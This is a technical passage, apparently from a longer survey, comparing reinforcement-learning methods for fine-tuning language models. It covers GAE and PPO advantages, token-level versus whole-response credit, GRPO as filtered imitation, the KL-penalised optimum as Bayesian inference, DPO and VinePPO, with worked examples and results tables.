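Here $V$ is the network's prediction, $r_t$ is the reward for that step, and the discount is 1. The value after the end of the episode is zero. GAE then adds up the present change and all later ones, with weights that shrink by a factor λ at each step:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

When λ is 0, a token gets credit only for the immediate change in the prediction. When λ is 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, and the token gets the final score minus the value of the prefix before it.

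Suppose a policy answers "It is Canberra" 60 per cent of the time when asked for the capital of Australia, and "It is Sydney" otherwise. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. With an accurate value network, the correct answer produces these advantages:

| Token | Value before it | λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 | One baseline for the whole response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
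| is | 0.6 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Canberra | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (end of text) | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

With λ at 0, all the credit goes to "Canberra", the one token that mattered, provided the network has learned that it is right. If the network still predicts 0.6 after that word, the whole 0.4 goes to the end-of-text token instead. Sampling more responses would not correct this while the prediction stays wrong. Schulman and colleagues consider such bias more harmful than noise because it can lead training to a poor solution even with unlimited data.

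When λ is 1, a wrong value prediction adds noise to the gradient estimate but doesn't bias it. The predicted value is constant for a given prefix, and the gradient of the next token's log-probability averages to zero over the possible next tokens. The proof that a baseline adds no bias therefore applies separately at each position, and the baseline can depend on everything before the token but not on the token itself.

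Developers usually choose a λ between the two. *DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) used 0.95 for responses of up to 1,024 tokens. At that setting, a change in the prediction 100 tokens later is weighted by only 0.6 per cent. The training signal for the early tokens of a long response therefore comes almost entirely from the value network's predictions rather than the score.

### How PPO uses the estimates

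Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, built PPO around advantage estimates of this kind. The program samples a batch of episodes with the current policy and calculates an advantage for every step. It then makes several passes over the batch, updating the policy and the value network, before it samples again. For each step, the policy update tries to increase

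$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)$$

where $\rho_t$ is the step's importance ratio and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. This is the clipping that GRPO took over, which stops updates to a token with a positive advantage once its ratio passes 1.2. The minimum makes it one-sided. If the advantage is −1 and the ratio is 1.5, the expression is −1.5, and the gradient still pushes the probability down. PPO thus stops rewarding a change that has gone far enough, but it can still undo a change in the wrong direction. The value network trains alongside the policy, by reducing the squared error of its predictions.

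*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) sees "an interesting contradiction" in combining PPO's token-by-token values with one score per response. The two are logically compatible, because an MDP can give all its reward at the end, but the value network must then learn which tokens mattered from scores for whole responses.

Many developers have decided that a value network is not worth training. Yang and colleagues find that methods without one dominate current practice, and that nearly all methods assign credit based on the full final outcome. They add that some researchers still expect value networks to help on long tasks.

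### Could token rewards reduce the number of samples?

Zhong and colleagues argue that the token-level MDP has a large advantage in principle, because it allows for a reward at every token. Their example has a vocabulary of $A$ tokens and responses of $H$ tokens. Each token's reward is its log-probability under a powerful language model $\pi^*$, and a response's reward is the sum of its tokens' rewards. The learner has to find the response with the highest reward.

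A learner given only the total reward for each response may have to try all $A^H$ responses, because one response's total implies nothing about another's. Rewards for each token let it rule out many responses at once. Zhong and colleagues assume that at least one response has a probability of $A^{-\xi}$ or more under the judge, where $\xi$ is usually much smaller than $H$. Adding tokens to a prefix can't raise its probability, so once a prefix falls below $A^{-\xi}$, no response that begins with it can be the best, and the learner can skip all of those responses. Zhong and colleagues conclude that $A^{\min(\xi+1,\,H)}$ tries are enough.

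In the earlier example of 20-token sentences and a vocabulary of 50,000, the learner that sees only totals faces about $10^{94}$ possibilities. If the best response has a probability of at least one in 50,000, so that $\xi$ is 1, the other learner needs 2.5 billion tries by this formula. The formula appears to leave out a factor of up to $H$. With a vocabulary of two tokens, responses of length ten and $\xi = 1$, the formula gives four tries, but a learner that guesses wrongly at each position in turn needs about ten. Multiplying by $H = 20$ in the larger example gives 50 billion tries, still far fewer than $10^{94}$.

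The assumptions limit what this result means for RLHF. The learner receives 20 error-free numbers for each response instead of one. Developers who rewrite an ordinary final score as an MDP, with zeros for all the earlier tokens, gain no such information. Under the judge's rewards, a response also cannot recover from a bad start, whereas people may well like a response that corrects its own early mistake. The figure of $A^H$ does not account for generalisation between responses or the head start that pretraining gives.

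A second theorem by Zhong and colleagues covers token rewards inferred from comparisons of whole responses. It assumes that each token's reward is a weighted sum of known features. The learner fits the weights with the Bradley–Terry model, using the sum of the token rewards as the response's score, and lowers its estimates where it has little data. If the comparisons cover the text that the best policy would write, the shortfall from that policy shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons. The bound also contains a constant that can grow exponentially with the length of the response, unless the token rewards are correspondingly small. The theorem shows that token rewards can be learned from ordinary preference data, but it does not compare this learner with one that fits a single score per response.

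### A preference-trained model as a value function

To obtain token rewards in practice, Zhong and colleagues use direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023 that trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO relies on a property of the best policy for the KL-penalised objective. Under that policy, the score of a response equals

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

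where $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt and therefore cancels in the Bradley–Terry model. The log ratio can then stand in for the score in the reward model's loss, and developers can train the policy on that loss directly.

This derivation treats the response as a single action. Rafailov and colleagues repeat it in the token-level MDP, where the best policy has the form

$$\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t) = \exp\!\left(\frac{Q^*(s_t,a_t) - V^*(s_t)}{\beta}\right)$$

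$Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the total future reward, including the KL penalty terms, from choosing token $a_t$ and then following the best policy. $V^*(s_t)$ is the constant that makes the token probabilities sum to one. A language model turns its logits into probabilities in the same way, so Rafailov and colleagues read the logits as $Q^*$ values and conclude that every language model is optimal for some token-level reward. That reward might be bizarre, so the result means little until training on preferences ties the reward to something people want.

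By working backwards from the formula for $Q^*$, they obtain the meaning of the log ratio for a single token:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

When the only reward comes at the end, the log ratio of any earlier token is the change in value that the token causes. This has the same form as the advantage above, but for a different policy. PPO's value network predicts the reward the current policy will receive, while $V^*$ is the reward the best policy could receive after subtracting the KL penalty.

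Summing the equation over a whole response cancels the intermediate values again and leaves the total reward minus $V^*(s_0)$. Both responses in a comparison start from the same prompt, so $V^*(s_0)$ drops out, and the result is exactly the original DPO loss. Developers can therefore train a model with one score per response and still get a number for each token. If β is 0.1, a token that training has made a hundred times less likely gets −0.46, and one whose probability has not changed gets zero.

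Rafailov and colleagues examined these token rewards in a 2.8-billion-parameter model that they had trained to summarise Reddit posts. The writer of one post had said in an interview that they expected a salary of 38,000 to 45,000, and was then offered 38,000 for an entry-level job. The researchers altered a correct summary of the post so that the offer became 250,000 and the job a management position. The token rewards changed mainly at the two errors. This result is encouraging, but it rests on a few examples judged by eye, and the researchers call for larger studies.

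Such numbers may also be unreliable in general. Xiao and colleagues point out that the training data contain labels only for complete responses, which makes the best policy hard to reach in practice. Even a perfectly trained model would add no information about people's preferences, because the scores of all possible responses, together with the reference model and β, already determine every $V^*$. DPO expresses the same judgements in a form that might be easier to learn from.

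Zhong and colleagues put that possibility to use in an algorithm they call Reinforced Token Optimization. They first train a DPO model on the comparisons and then run PPO with the following reward for each token:

$$\beta_1 \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} - \beta_2 \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The first term rewards tokens that DPO made more likely, and the second is the usual KL penalty. $\beta_1$ is 0.05 and $\beta_2$ is 0.01. The last token also receives a score from a small ordinary reward model, to stop responses from becoming extremely long or short. The paper reports better benchmark results than with standard PPO.

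### Where the two formulations agree and part

In the token-level MDP, REINFORCE multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability by the reward that arrives from that token onwards. With one final score and no discounting, this is $r(x,y)$ for every token. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so

$$\sum_t r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

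The right-hand side is the bandit's update. The two sides are equal for every sampled response, not just on average, and they remain equal after subtracting a baseline that depends only on the prompt. Calling each token an action therefore does not by itself separate "moonbeams" from "PV cells".

With λ at 1, a baseline that depends on the prefix changes the noise in the gradient but not its average. In the Canberra example, the end-of-text token gets an advantage of 0, compared with 0.4 under a single baseline. A λ below 1 can also change the average if the value network is wrong.

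The two formulations also treat intermediate rewards differently. Suppose a checker gives 1 point for a correct first step in a calculation and nothing for a faulty second step. The bandit credits every token with the total of 1 point. The token-level method credits only the first step, because the tokens of the second came too late to affect that reward. Some intermediate rewards change the learning signal without changing the goal. Let $\Phi$ be any function of the text so far that is zero at the end. If developers add $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to each token's reward, the additions sum to $-\Phi(x)$ over the response. The bandit's reward shifts only by a constant for each prompt, and the best policy stays the same, but the token-level learner gets feedback sooner. Schulman and colleagues show that GAE amounts to this kind of reward shaping, with the value network as $\Phi$.

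The KL penalty works similarly. Suppose a response has three tokens, a score of 2, and penalties of 0.1, 0.3 and 0. If the program subtracts the total penalty from the score, it multiplies every token's gradient by 1.6. If it applies each penalty at its own token, the multipliers are 1.6, 1.7 and 2.0, because a token's multiplier leaves out the penalties before it. Those earlier penalties depend only on the prefix, so they act as a baseline and the average gradient is unchanged. With GAE and a λ below 1, where the penalties are applied matters more, because later penalties affect a token's multiplier less than its own penalty does.

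The remaining difference is off-policy correction. A strict bandit method uses the importance ratio of the whole response, which is the product of the token ratios, while PPO uses each token's ratio separately. When the token ratios are very close to 1, their product is almost equal to 1 plus the sum of their deviations from 1, and the two corrections lead to nearly the same update. This approximation soon becomes inaccurate over a long response. In the earlier example of 1,000 tokens with a combined ratio of about 21,000, the deviations add up to only 10, so the approximation gives 11.

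## The case that this is filtered imitation or inference

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example responses by raising their log-probabilities. The bandit update also adjusts log-probabilities, but it uses the model's own responses and multiplies each response's gradient by an advantage. Some researchers conclude that the name "reinforcement learning" overstates what this method does. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only?* that GRPO amounts to supervised fine-tuning on filtered responses. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that KL-penalised training is a Bayesian update of the reference model. Both groups share the bandit view's premise that the whole response is a single choice, and disagree with that view only about what follows from it.

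### From GRPO to a weighted likelihood

Samineni and colleagues simplify GRPO's objective in four steps. They drop the KL penalty, on the grounds that earlier work found it had little effect. They assume that the importance ratios stay inside the clipping range. Every token in a response has the same advantage, so they move the advantage outside the sum over tokens. Finally, with rewards of 0 and 1, all the correct responses to a prompt share one positive advantage $A^+$ and all the wrong ones share a negative advantage $A^-$. For a group of $G$ responses, the gradient becomes

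$$\frac{1}{G}\left[\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{correct}} \frac{A^+}{|y_i|} \sum_t \rho_{i,t}\,\nabla_\theta \ell_{i,t} \;+ \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{wrong}} \frac{A^-}{|y_i|} \sum_t \rho_{i,t}\,\nabla_\theta \ell_{i,t}\right]$$

where $\ell_{i,t}$ is the log-probability of token $t$ in response $i$, given the prompt and the tokens before it, $|y_i|$ is the length of the response in tokens and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the importance ratio. The first half is supervised fine-tuning on the correct responses, with a weight. The second half does the reverse to the wrong ones.

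Methods that only imitate good responses are older than GRPO. In reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT), for example, the model generates several responses to each prompt, a filter keeps the best, and the model learns to imitate those before generating the next batch. Samineni and colleagues also train on the wrong responses, with a negative weight, and call this filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning.

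The algebra is correct, but it would apply equally to a robot learning to walk, because every policy gradient is the gradient of a weighted log-likelihood. By the same argument, REINFORCE, published in 1992, would also be supervised learning. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) instead treats a filtered imitation method as reinforcement learning, describing RAFT as a variant of REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0. The derivation does confirm that GRPO doesn't identify which tokens contributed to the reward, but the bandit formulation already implies this.

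### How the filtered methods performed

Samineni and colleagues compared GRPO with three filtered methods, which trained on correct responses, on wrong responses, or on both with fixed weights of 0.5 and −0.5. They used GSM8K and Countdown and sampled five responses per prompt. The table gives the percentage of test problems that two Qwen-2.5 models solved.

| Training method | GSM8K, 0.5B | Countdown, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | Countdown, 1.5B |
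|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.05 | 22.67 | 0.09 |
| GRPO | 55.87 | 37.73 | 78.24 | 71.43 |
| GRPO without the KL penalty | 55.19 | 42.43 | 76.87 | 70.82 |
| Correct responses only | 51.71 | 44.01 | 74.98 | 53.57 |
| Wrong responses only | 55.27 | 0.00 | 76.04 | 0.00 |
| Both | 55.72 | 37.86 | 76.37 | 65.89 |

The two-sided method nearly matches GRPO on GSM8K. The results are also close with larger models, where it scored 83.7 against GRPO's 82.4 with DeepSeek-Math-7B and 91.5 against 92.1 with Qwen3-8B.

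The Countdown results support the claim less well. With the 1.5B model, GRPO beat the two-sided method by 5.5 points and the positive-only method by almost 18, which Samineni and colleagues describe as "slightly better results". The KL penalty explains little of this, since GRPO scored almost as well without it. With 1,000 test problems, the 5.5-point gap has a standard error of about 2 points, so the choice of test problems probably doesn't explain it, although variation between training runs might. With the 0.5B model, the order reversed, and the positive-only method beat GRPO by 6 points. With a 3B Llama model, all three scored within about 2 points of each other. These results suggest that the methods often perform similarly, but don't show that they are equivalent.

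Another problem with the comparison is that the two-sided method is REINFORCE with a fixed baseline and some of GRPO's components. Its fixed weights are the advantages from subtracting a constant baseline of 0.5 from rewards of 1 and 0. It keeps GRPO's importance ratios and clipping, and it skips groups whose responses are all correct or all wrong.

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, tested almost the same algorithm and called it Reinforce-Rej, a "minimal extension of policy gradient". Averaged over three mathematics benchmarks, it scored 56.4 against GRPO's 56.3 with a 7B Qwen model, and 28.5 against 28.4 with a 3B Llama model. Their paper is inconsistent with Samineni and colleagues' claims that Reinforce-Rej leaves out negative samples and slightly underperforms GRPO.

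Both experiments thus compare two ways of weighting a policy gradient. If one response in five is correct, GRPO gives it a weight of 2 and the fixed method gives it 0.5, while both give each incorrect response −0.5. GRPO's larger weight for rare successes may have helped the 1.5B model on Countdown, where almost none of its responses were correct at first, but it gave the 0.5B model no advantage.

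### What negative weights add

If training samples from the current policy and takes one step per batch, negative weights don't change the average direction of the update. Rewards of 1 and 0, 0.5 and −0.5, or 0 and −1 differ only by a constant, which cancels on average like any baseline. Training on correct responses alone (1 and 0) would therefore give the same average update as training on wrong responses alone (0 and −1). The differences in practice must come from noise and from departures from these conditions, such as skipping some groups or taking several steps on one batch.

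The noise affects positive-only and negative-only training very differently. Suppose a model can give two correct answers to a prompt, each with probability 0.45, and one wrong answer with probability 0.1. As in the earlier three-response example, it stores one logit per answer and takes steps of size 1. Under positive-only training, sampling the first correct answer raises its probability to 0.67 and lowers the second correct answer's to 0.25. The model will now sample the second answer less often, so that answer may never recover. Under negative-only training, nine samples in ten are correct and change nothing. When the model samples the wrong answer, that answer's probability falls to 0.03 and each correct answer's rises to 0.49.

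Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, found this pattern in a 7B Qwen model trained on 7,500 mathematics problems. They measured how often a single response was correct and how often at least one of 256 was.

| Training method | One response | At least one of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 |
| Correct responses only | 74.1 | 91.2 |
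| Wrong responses only | 75.7 | 96.9 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 |
| Both, with correct responses at one tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 |

Positive-only training also made the model's output much less random, while negative-only training kept it about as varied as before. Xiong and colleagues saw the same loss of variety with RAFT++, which imitates only correct responses and adds importance ratios and clipping to RAFT. It learned faster than GRPO at first but slowed down after about 100 iterations. Its final accuracy was only slightly lower than GRPO's, at 56.1 against 56.3 for Qwen and 27.6 against 28.4 for Llama.

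Negative weights can also do harm. In the same study, plain REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and −1 scored 24.2 with the Llama model, well below RAFT++. The biggest improvement came from skipping prompts to which every response was wrong. With no baseline, training on such a prompt lowers the probability of every sampled response without identifying a better one. Subtracting the group's average reward also removes this effect, but doing so alone did not raise the reward in the study's tests, so the missing baseline cannot be the whole explanation.

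A negative weight makes a sampled response less likely, and the model's existing probabilities determine what replaces it. This works when a good answer is already fairly likely, and Zhu and colleagues recommend their reweighted method for models with strong prior knowledge. If good answers were too unlikely at the start, that could explain why negative-only training scored zero on Countdown. The 0.5B model's success on GSM8K does not contradict this, because its low initial score may again have been mostly due to answer format.

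Supervised methods can also learn from mistakes, however. *NFT* (2025) presents one that uses the model's wrong responses and clearly outperforms supervised methods that don't. This method is mathematically equivalent to GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, when training is strictly on-policy.

### What fresh samples add

Ordinary imitation uses a fixed set of examples, whereas GRPO and the filtered methods keep generating new ones, which gives the model more to learn from as it improves. A model that solves a problem 5 per cent of the time will usually fail all eight attempts in a group. Once it solves the problem 20 per cent of the time, it has an 83 per cent chance of at least one success. A dataset collected at the start would still contain few or no solutions to that problem.

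Fresh samples matter even more for negative weights. A log-probability has no lower limit, so continued training on a fixed set of wrong responses could lower their log-probabilities indefinitely, with unpredictable effects on other text. With fresh samples, the model stops producing a wrong response once its probability is low enough, so training stops lowering it further.

Training on even slightly outdated responses can hurt performance. Xiong and colleagues took several gradient steps on each batch, so the later steps used responses from an older policy. Adding importance ratios and clipping to RAFT, which makes it RAFT++, raised its score with Qwen from 52.3 to 56.1. That gain was much larger than the 0.2-point difference between RAFT++ and GRPO. Adding importance ratios without clipping gave a lower score than plain RAFT.

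Samineni and colleagues agree that fresh samples are important, and attribute the value of these methods to "on-policy exploration and outcome-based filtering". That phrase reasonably describes learning in a bandit problem. "Imitation" fits less well, because there is no expert to copy and the examples change as the learner changes.

### Why wrong responses get longer

Models trained with GRPO tend to write longer and longer responses, which DeepSeek presented as a sign of improved reasoning. Samineni and colleagues instead attribute the growth to the training method's combination of spreading one advantage evenly over all the tokens and scaling by length. On Countdown, they found that wrong responses first became shorter and then much longer under GRPO and the two-sided filtered method, but not under the positive-only one.

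The bias comes only from the scaling. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces it to the factor $1/|y_i|$ in GRPO's formula, which divides each token's advantage by the length of the response. If two wrong responses both have an advantage of −1, each token of a 100-token response gets a weight of −0.01 and each token of a 1,000-token response gets −0.001. Each token of the longer response is penalised less, so the model learns to write longer responses when it is wrong. For correct responses, the effect reverses and favours short ones.

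The bandit gradient contains no such factor. It multiplies the gradient of the whole response's log-probability by the advantage, so every token gets the full −1 however long the response is. Credit can therefore be uniform without this bias. For a fixed baseline, dividing by length amounts to changing the bandit's payoff from the advantage to the advantage per token, which developers did not set out to maximise.

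In Dr. GRPO, their variant of GRPO, Liu and colleagues removed the divisions by length and by the standard deviation. A program can divide by a constant instead of the length, such as the maximum response length, to keep the numbers in a convenient range. This only changes the step size. Liu and colleagues also found the length division in all five open-source versions of PPO they examined, although PPO's published formula doesn't include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where the division is harmless because every text block has the same length.

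They tested the change on a 1.5B Qwen model. Responses still grew longer as the reward rose, so the bias does not account for all the growth. But under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off, and under Dr. GRPO they did not. Dr. GRPO's wrong responses were also much shorter on the test problems. This is better evidence about the cause than the Countdown curves, because Samineni and colleagues did not test a version without the division. The problems a model still gets wrong late in training are also likely to be the hardest, and those may need longer attempts under any method.

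Length bias does not seem to explain why training on correct responses and training on wrong ones give different results. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) repeated such a comparison with Dr. GRPO, the unbiased version of GRPO, and found the same performance trends. Dr. GRPO has since become a standard fix, and the guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends it when responses grow longer without becoming more accurate.

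### The best policy under the KL penalty

Without the penalty, the best policy always writes the highest-scoring response. Korbak and colleagues call this "distribution collapse" and point out that neither better exploration nor a perfect reward model would prevent it. People would not want a model that could write only one poem about autumn, even if they agreed that it was the best possible one.

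With the KL penalty, the best policy has an exact formula. For one prompt, the objective $J(\pi)$ is the average of $r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's responses. Now define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and dividing by the total:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

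Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. When we substitute this for the score in the objective, the reference probabilities cancel and leave

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and equals zero only when $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ are the same, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. In the three-response example, with the starting policy as the reference model, it works out as follows:

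| Response | Reference probability | Score | Best policy, β = 2 | Best policy, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.1 | 4 | 0.29 | 0.59 |

The expected score rises from 1.6 under the reference model to 2.19 when β is 2 and to 3.00 when β is 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, C's 3-point lead over A means people prefer C to A by odds of about 20:1. When β is 1, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of C against A by the same factor, raising them from 1:6 to about 3.3:1.

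### Reading the formula as Bayesian inference

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. The formula for $\pi^*$ has the same form, with the reference model as the prior, $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the likelihood, and the best policy as the posterior. Korbak and colleagues take the evidence to be the statement that the response is optimal, which has a probability that depends on the response's score.

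A likelihood cannot exceed 1, so no score can be positive, but we can meet this condition by subtracting a constant from every score, which does not change the best policy. Subtracting 4 in the example, with β at 1, gives likelihoods of 0.05, 0.14 and 1 for A, B and C. An editor who accepted drafts from the reference model with these probabilities would accept about 17 per cent of them, and the accepted drafts would consist of A, B and C in the proportions 0.18, 0.24 and 0.59. A model that perfectly imitated the accepted drafts would be the best policy for the KL-penalised bandit, so filtered imitation at these acceptance rates gives the same policy as Bayesian inference.

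With real prompts, such an editor might have to reject an enormous number of drafts. Training instead searches for the network whose distribution is closest to the posterior, as measured by $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which statisticians call variational inference. Korbak and colleagues value separating the choice of a target distribution from the method of approximating it, because either can go wrong independently. The target need not come from a reward model. To stop a chatbot from swearing, for example, developers could set the likelihood to 0 for any response with a swear word and to 1 for all others. The target would then exclude responses with swear words and keep the reference model's relative odds among the rest.

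They also claim that RLHF succeeds because it minimises a divergence, and that maximising reward is incidental. Maximising reward without the KL penalty makes models repetitive and less fluent. A method called generative distributional control gets comparable results by minimising the KL divergence in the opposite direction, an objective that cannot be rewritten as maximising an expected reward.

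This is a good argument that bare reward maximisation is the wrong goal for a language model, but a weaker one against calling the training reinforcement learning, because the two objectives are equal up to a constant and a program would compute the same gradient for both. The connection is also old in the field. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), which proves the result for whole sequences of states, traces it to earlier work on control as inference.

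The Bayesian reading also has limits. Developers set β, so the likelihood is chosen rather than measured. Halving β squares the likelihood, which is like counting the same evidence twice. If the reward model overrates a response, the posterior will too. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which helped bring the reading into AI safety research, notes that training approaches the posterior as it converges, so a run that stops early may be some way from it. Korbak and colleagues say their account does not yet explain some regularities in RLHF experiments and gives little help with choosing settings.

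The inference view also fits poorly when developers leave out the penalty, as Liu and colleagues did because a verifiable reward stays accurate however far the policy moves. As β shrinks towards zero, the posterior approaches the reference model restricted to its correct responses, which keep their relative odds. With no penalty at all, a policy that always gives the same correct answer scores just as well. How much variety survives then depends on the training algorithm, as the contrast between positive-only and negative-only training suggests.

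### Direct preference optimisation

The formula for $\pi^*$ is also the source of DPO, which uses a policy's log ratios as scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the method from the rearranged version above. Nobody can compute $Z$ for real prompts, because it is a sum over every possible response, but it cancels in a comparison. In the example with β at 1, the log ratio is 1.77 for C and −1.23 for A, and the difference is exactly the 3 points between their scores. With the log ratios of the policy being trained in place of the scores, the reward model's loss becomes a loss for the policy:

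$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Training on this loss makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones, and it can use a fixed set of comparisons, without sampling during training. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat PPO at summarising and at single-turn dialogue. On mathematics, however, DPO averaged 48.8 when Xiong and colleagues ran it repeatedly on fresh responses from the 7B Qwen model, compared with 52.3 for RAFT and 56.3 for GRPO.

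## Does finer credit than one score per response improve training?

A training algorithm that treats each token as an action can credit some tokens more than others, but it must estimate that credit from scores for whole responses. In 2024, Ahmadian and colleagues tested whether this finer credit helps in RLHF.

### REINFORCE, RLOO and PPO in 2024

They trained Pythia-6.9B for Reddit post summarisation and dialogue, and Llama-7B only for dialogue. In each setting, the methods below optimised responses against the same reward model. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' responses to 1,000 test prompts with the dataset's reference responses. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won.

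| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, two responses per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Token-level policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

Comparing REINFORCE with the token-level gradient is the cleanest test of treating a response as one action rather than many, and their results differ by only 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 percentage points in the three settings. With 1,000 prompts, the difference between two of these percentages has a standard error of about 2 points. Separate training runs add more variation, which may be why RLOO did better with two responses than with four in one setting.

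Even this comparison changes the baseline as well as the unit of action. REINFORCE subtracts the average of all the scores so far, while the token-level method subtracts a learned prediction for each prefix. A prefix baseline affects the noise in the gradient but not its average, so the experiment mainly compares two ways of reducing noise. The learned predictions did no better than the simple average. RLOO with four responses beat REINFORCE by 6 to 9 points while giving each response a single advantage, though it also sampled four times as many responses per prompt.

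PPO trails the token-level gradient by 3, 7 and 20 points, but the two methods differ in several ways. Ahmadian and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these differences using Llama-7B on the dialogue task. They ran PPO with the GAE setting λ at 1, 0.95, 0.5 and 0, where lower values rely more on the value network. The reward fell with each reduction in λ. Clipping mattered much less, affecting the loss less than 5 per cent of the time on average. Removing it together with the importance ratio slightly improved the results when λ was 1. Bias from the value network is therefore a likelier cause of PPO's poor results than the choice of tokens as actions.

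In these experiments, Ahmadian and colleagues fine-tuned their models only on short texts of at most 512 tokens. A long mathematical argument has many more places where training can assign credit wrongly.

### Estimating values by sampling

A program can estimate the value of a prefix by sampling several continuations and averaging their rewards, instead of training a value network. Most reinforcement learning environments cannot restart from the middle of an episode, but a language model can continue from any prefix given only the text so far. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) replaced PPO's value network with these averages and left the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

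For a prefix $s_t$, the estimate is

$$\hat{V}(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k$$

where $r_1, \dots, r_K$ are the rewards of $K$ fresh continuations. The advantage of a step is the estimate after it minus the estimate before it. This has no systematic error even when $K$ is 1, though it is then very noisy. To save computation, VinePPO estimates values only at the boundaries between reasoning steps and gives every token in a step the same advantage. By default it samples nine continuations from each boundary and does not train on them. For a response with ten equal steps, that means 90 continuations, which together contain about as much text as 50 full responses.

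Kazemnejad and colleagues trained RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH and GSM8K, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They tuned PPO extensively and gave VinePPO the same settings, so the two methods differed only in how they estimated value. VinePPO was more accurate than PPO, GRPO and RLOO for both models on both datasets, and its lead was larger on MATH, the harder set. It also reached higher test accuracy for a given training accuracy, which is useful when good training problems are scarce.

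The extra sampling made each update up to five times slower than PPO's for the small model and up to twice as slow for the large one. VinePPO needed so many fewer updates that it still reached PPO's best accuracy sooner:

| | RhoMath 1.1B | DeepSeekMath 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in gradient steps | 9 times | 2.8 times |
| Reduction in time | 3.0 times | 1.51 times |

Raising $K$ from 1 to 3 to 9 improved accuracy in the small model and shortened training overall.

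This is the best evidence that accurate credit helps, because the algorithm and its settings stay fixed while the value estimates improve. It is weaker evidence against the bandit methods, because every method trained on 64 responses per problem, but VinePPO also sampled continuations that this number doesn't include. GRPO and RLOO might have closed some of the gap if they had used the same computing time for larger groups.

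### What value networks learn

Kazemnejad and colleagues also measured how accurate PPO's value network was. They sampled 256 continuations from each of many prefixes and treated the average reward as the correct value. For the 7B model on MATH, at most 65 per cent of the network's predictions fell within 0.05 of this value, and far fewer did early in training. For VinePPO's estimates, the share was 70 to 90 per cent. Given five possible next steps from the same point, the network identified the best one at close to chance level for most of training. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution, while VinePPO's shrank.

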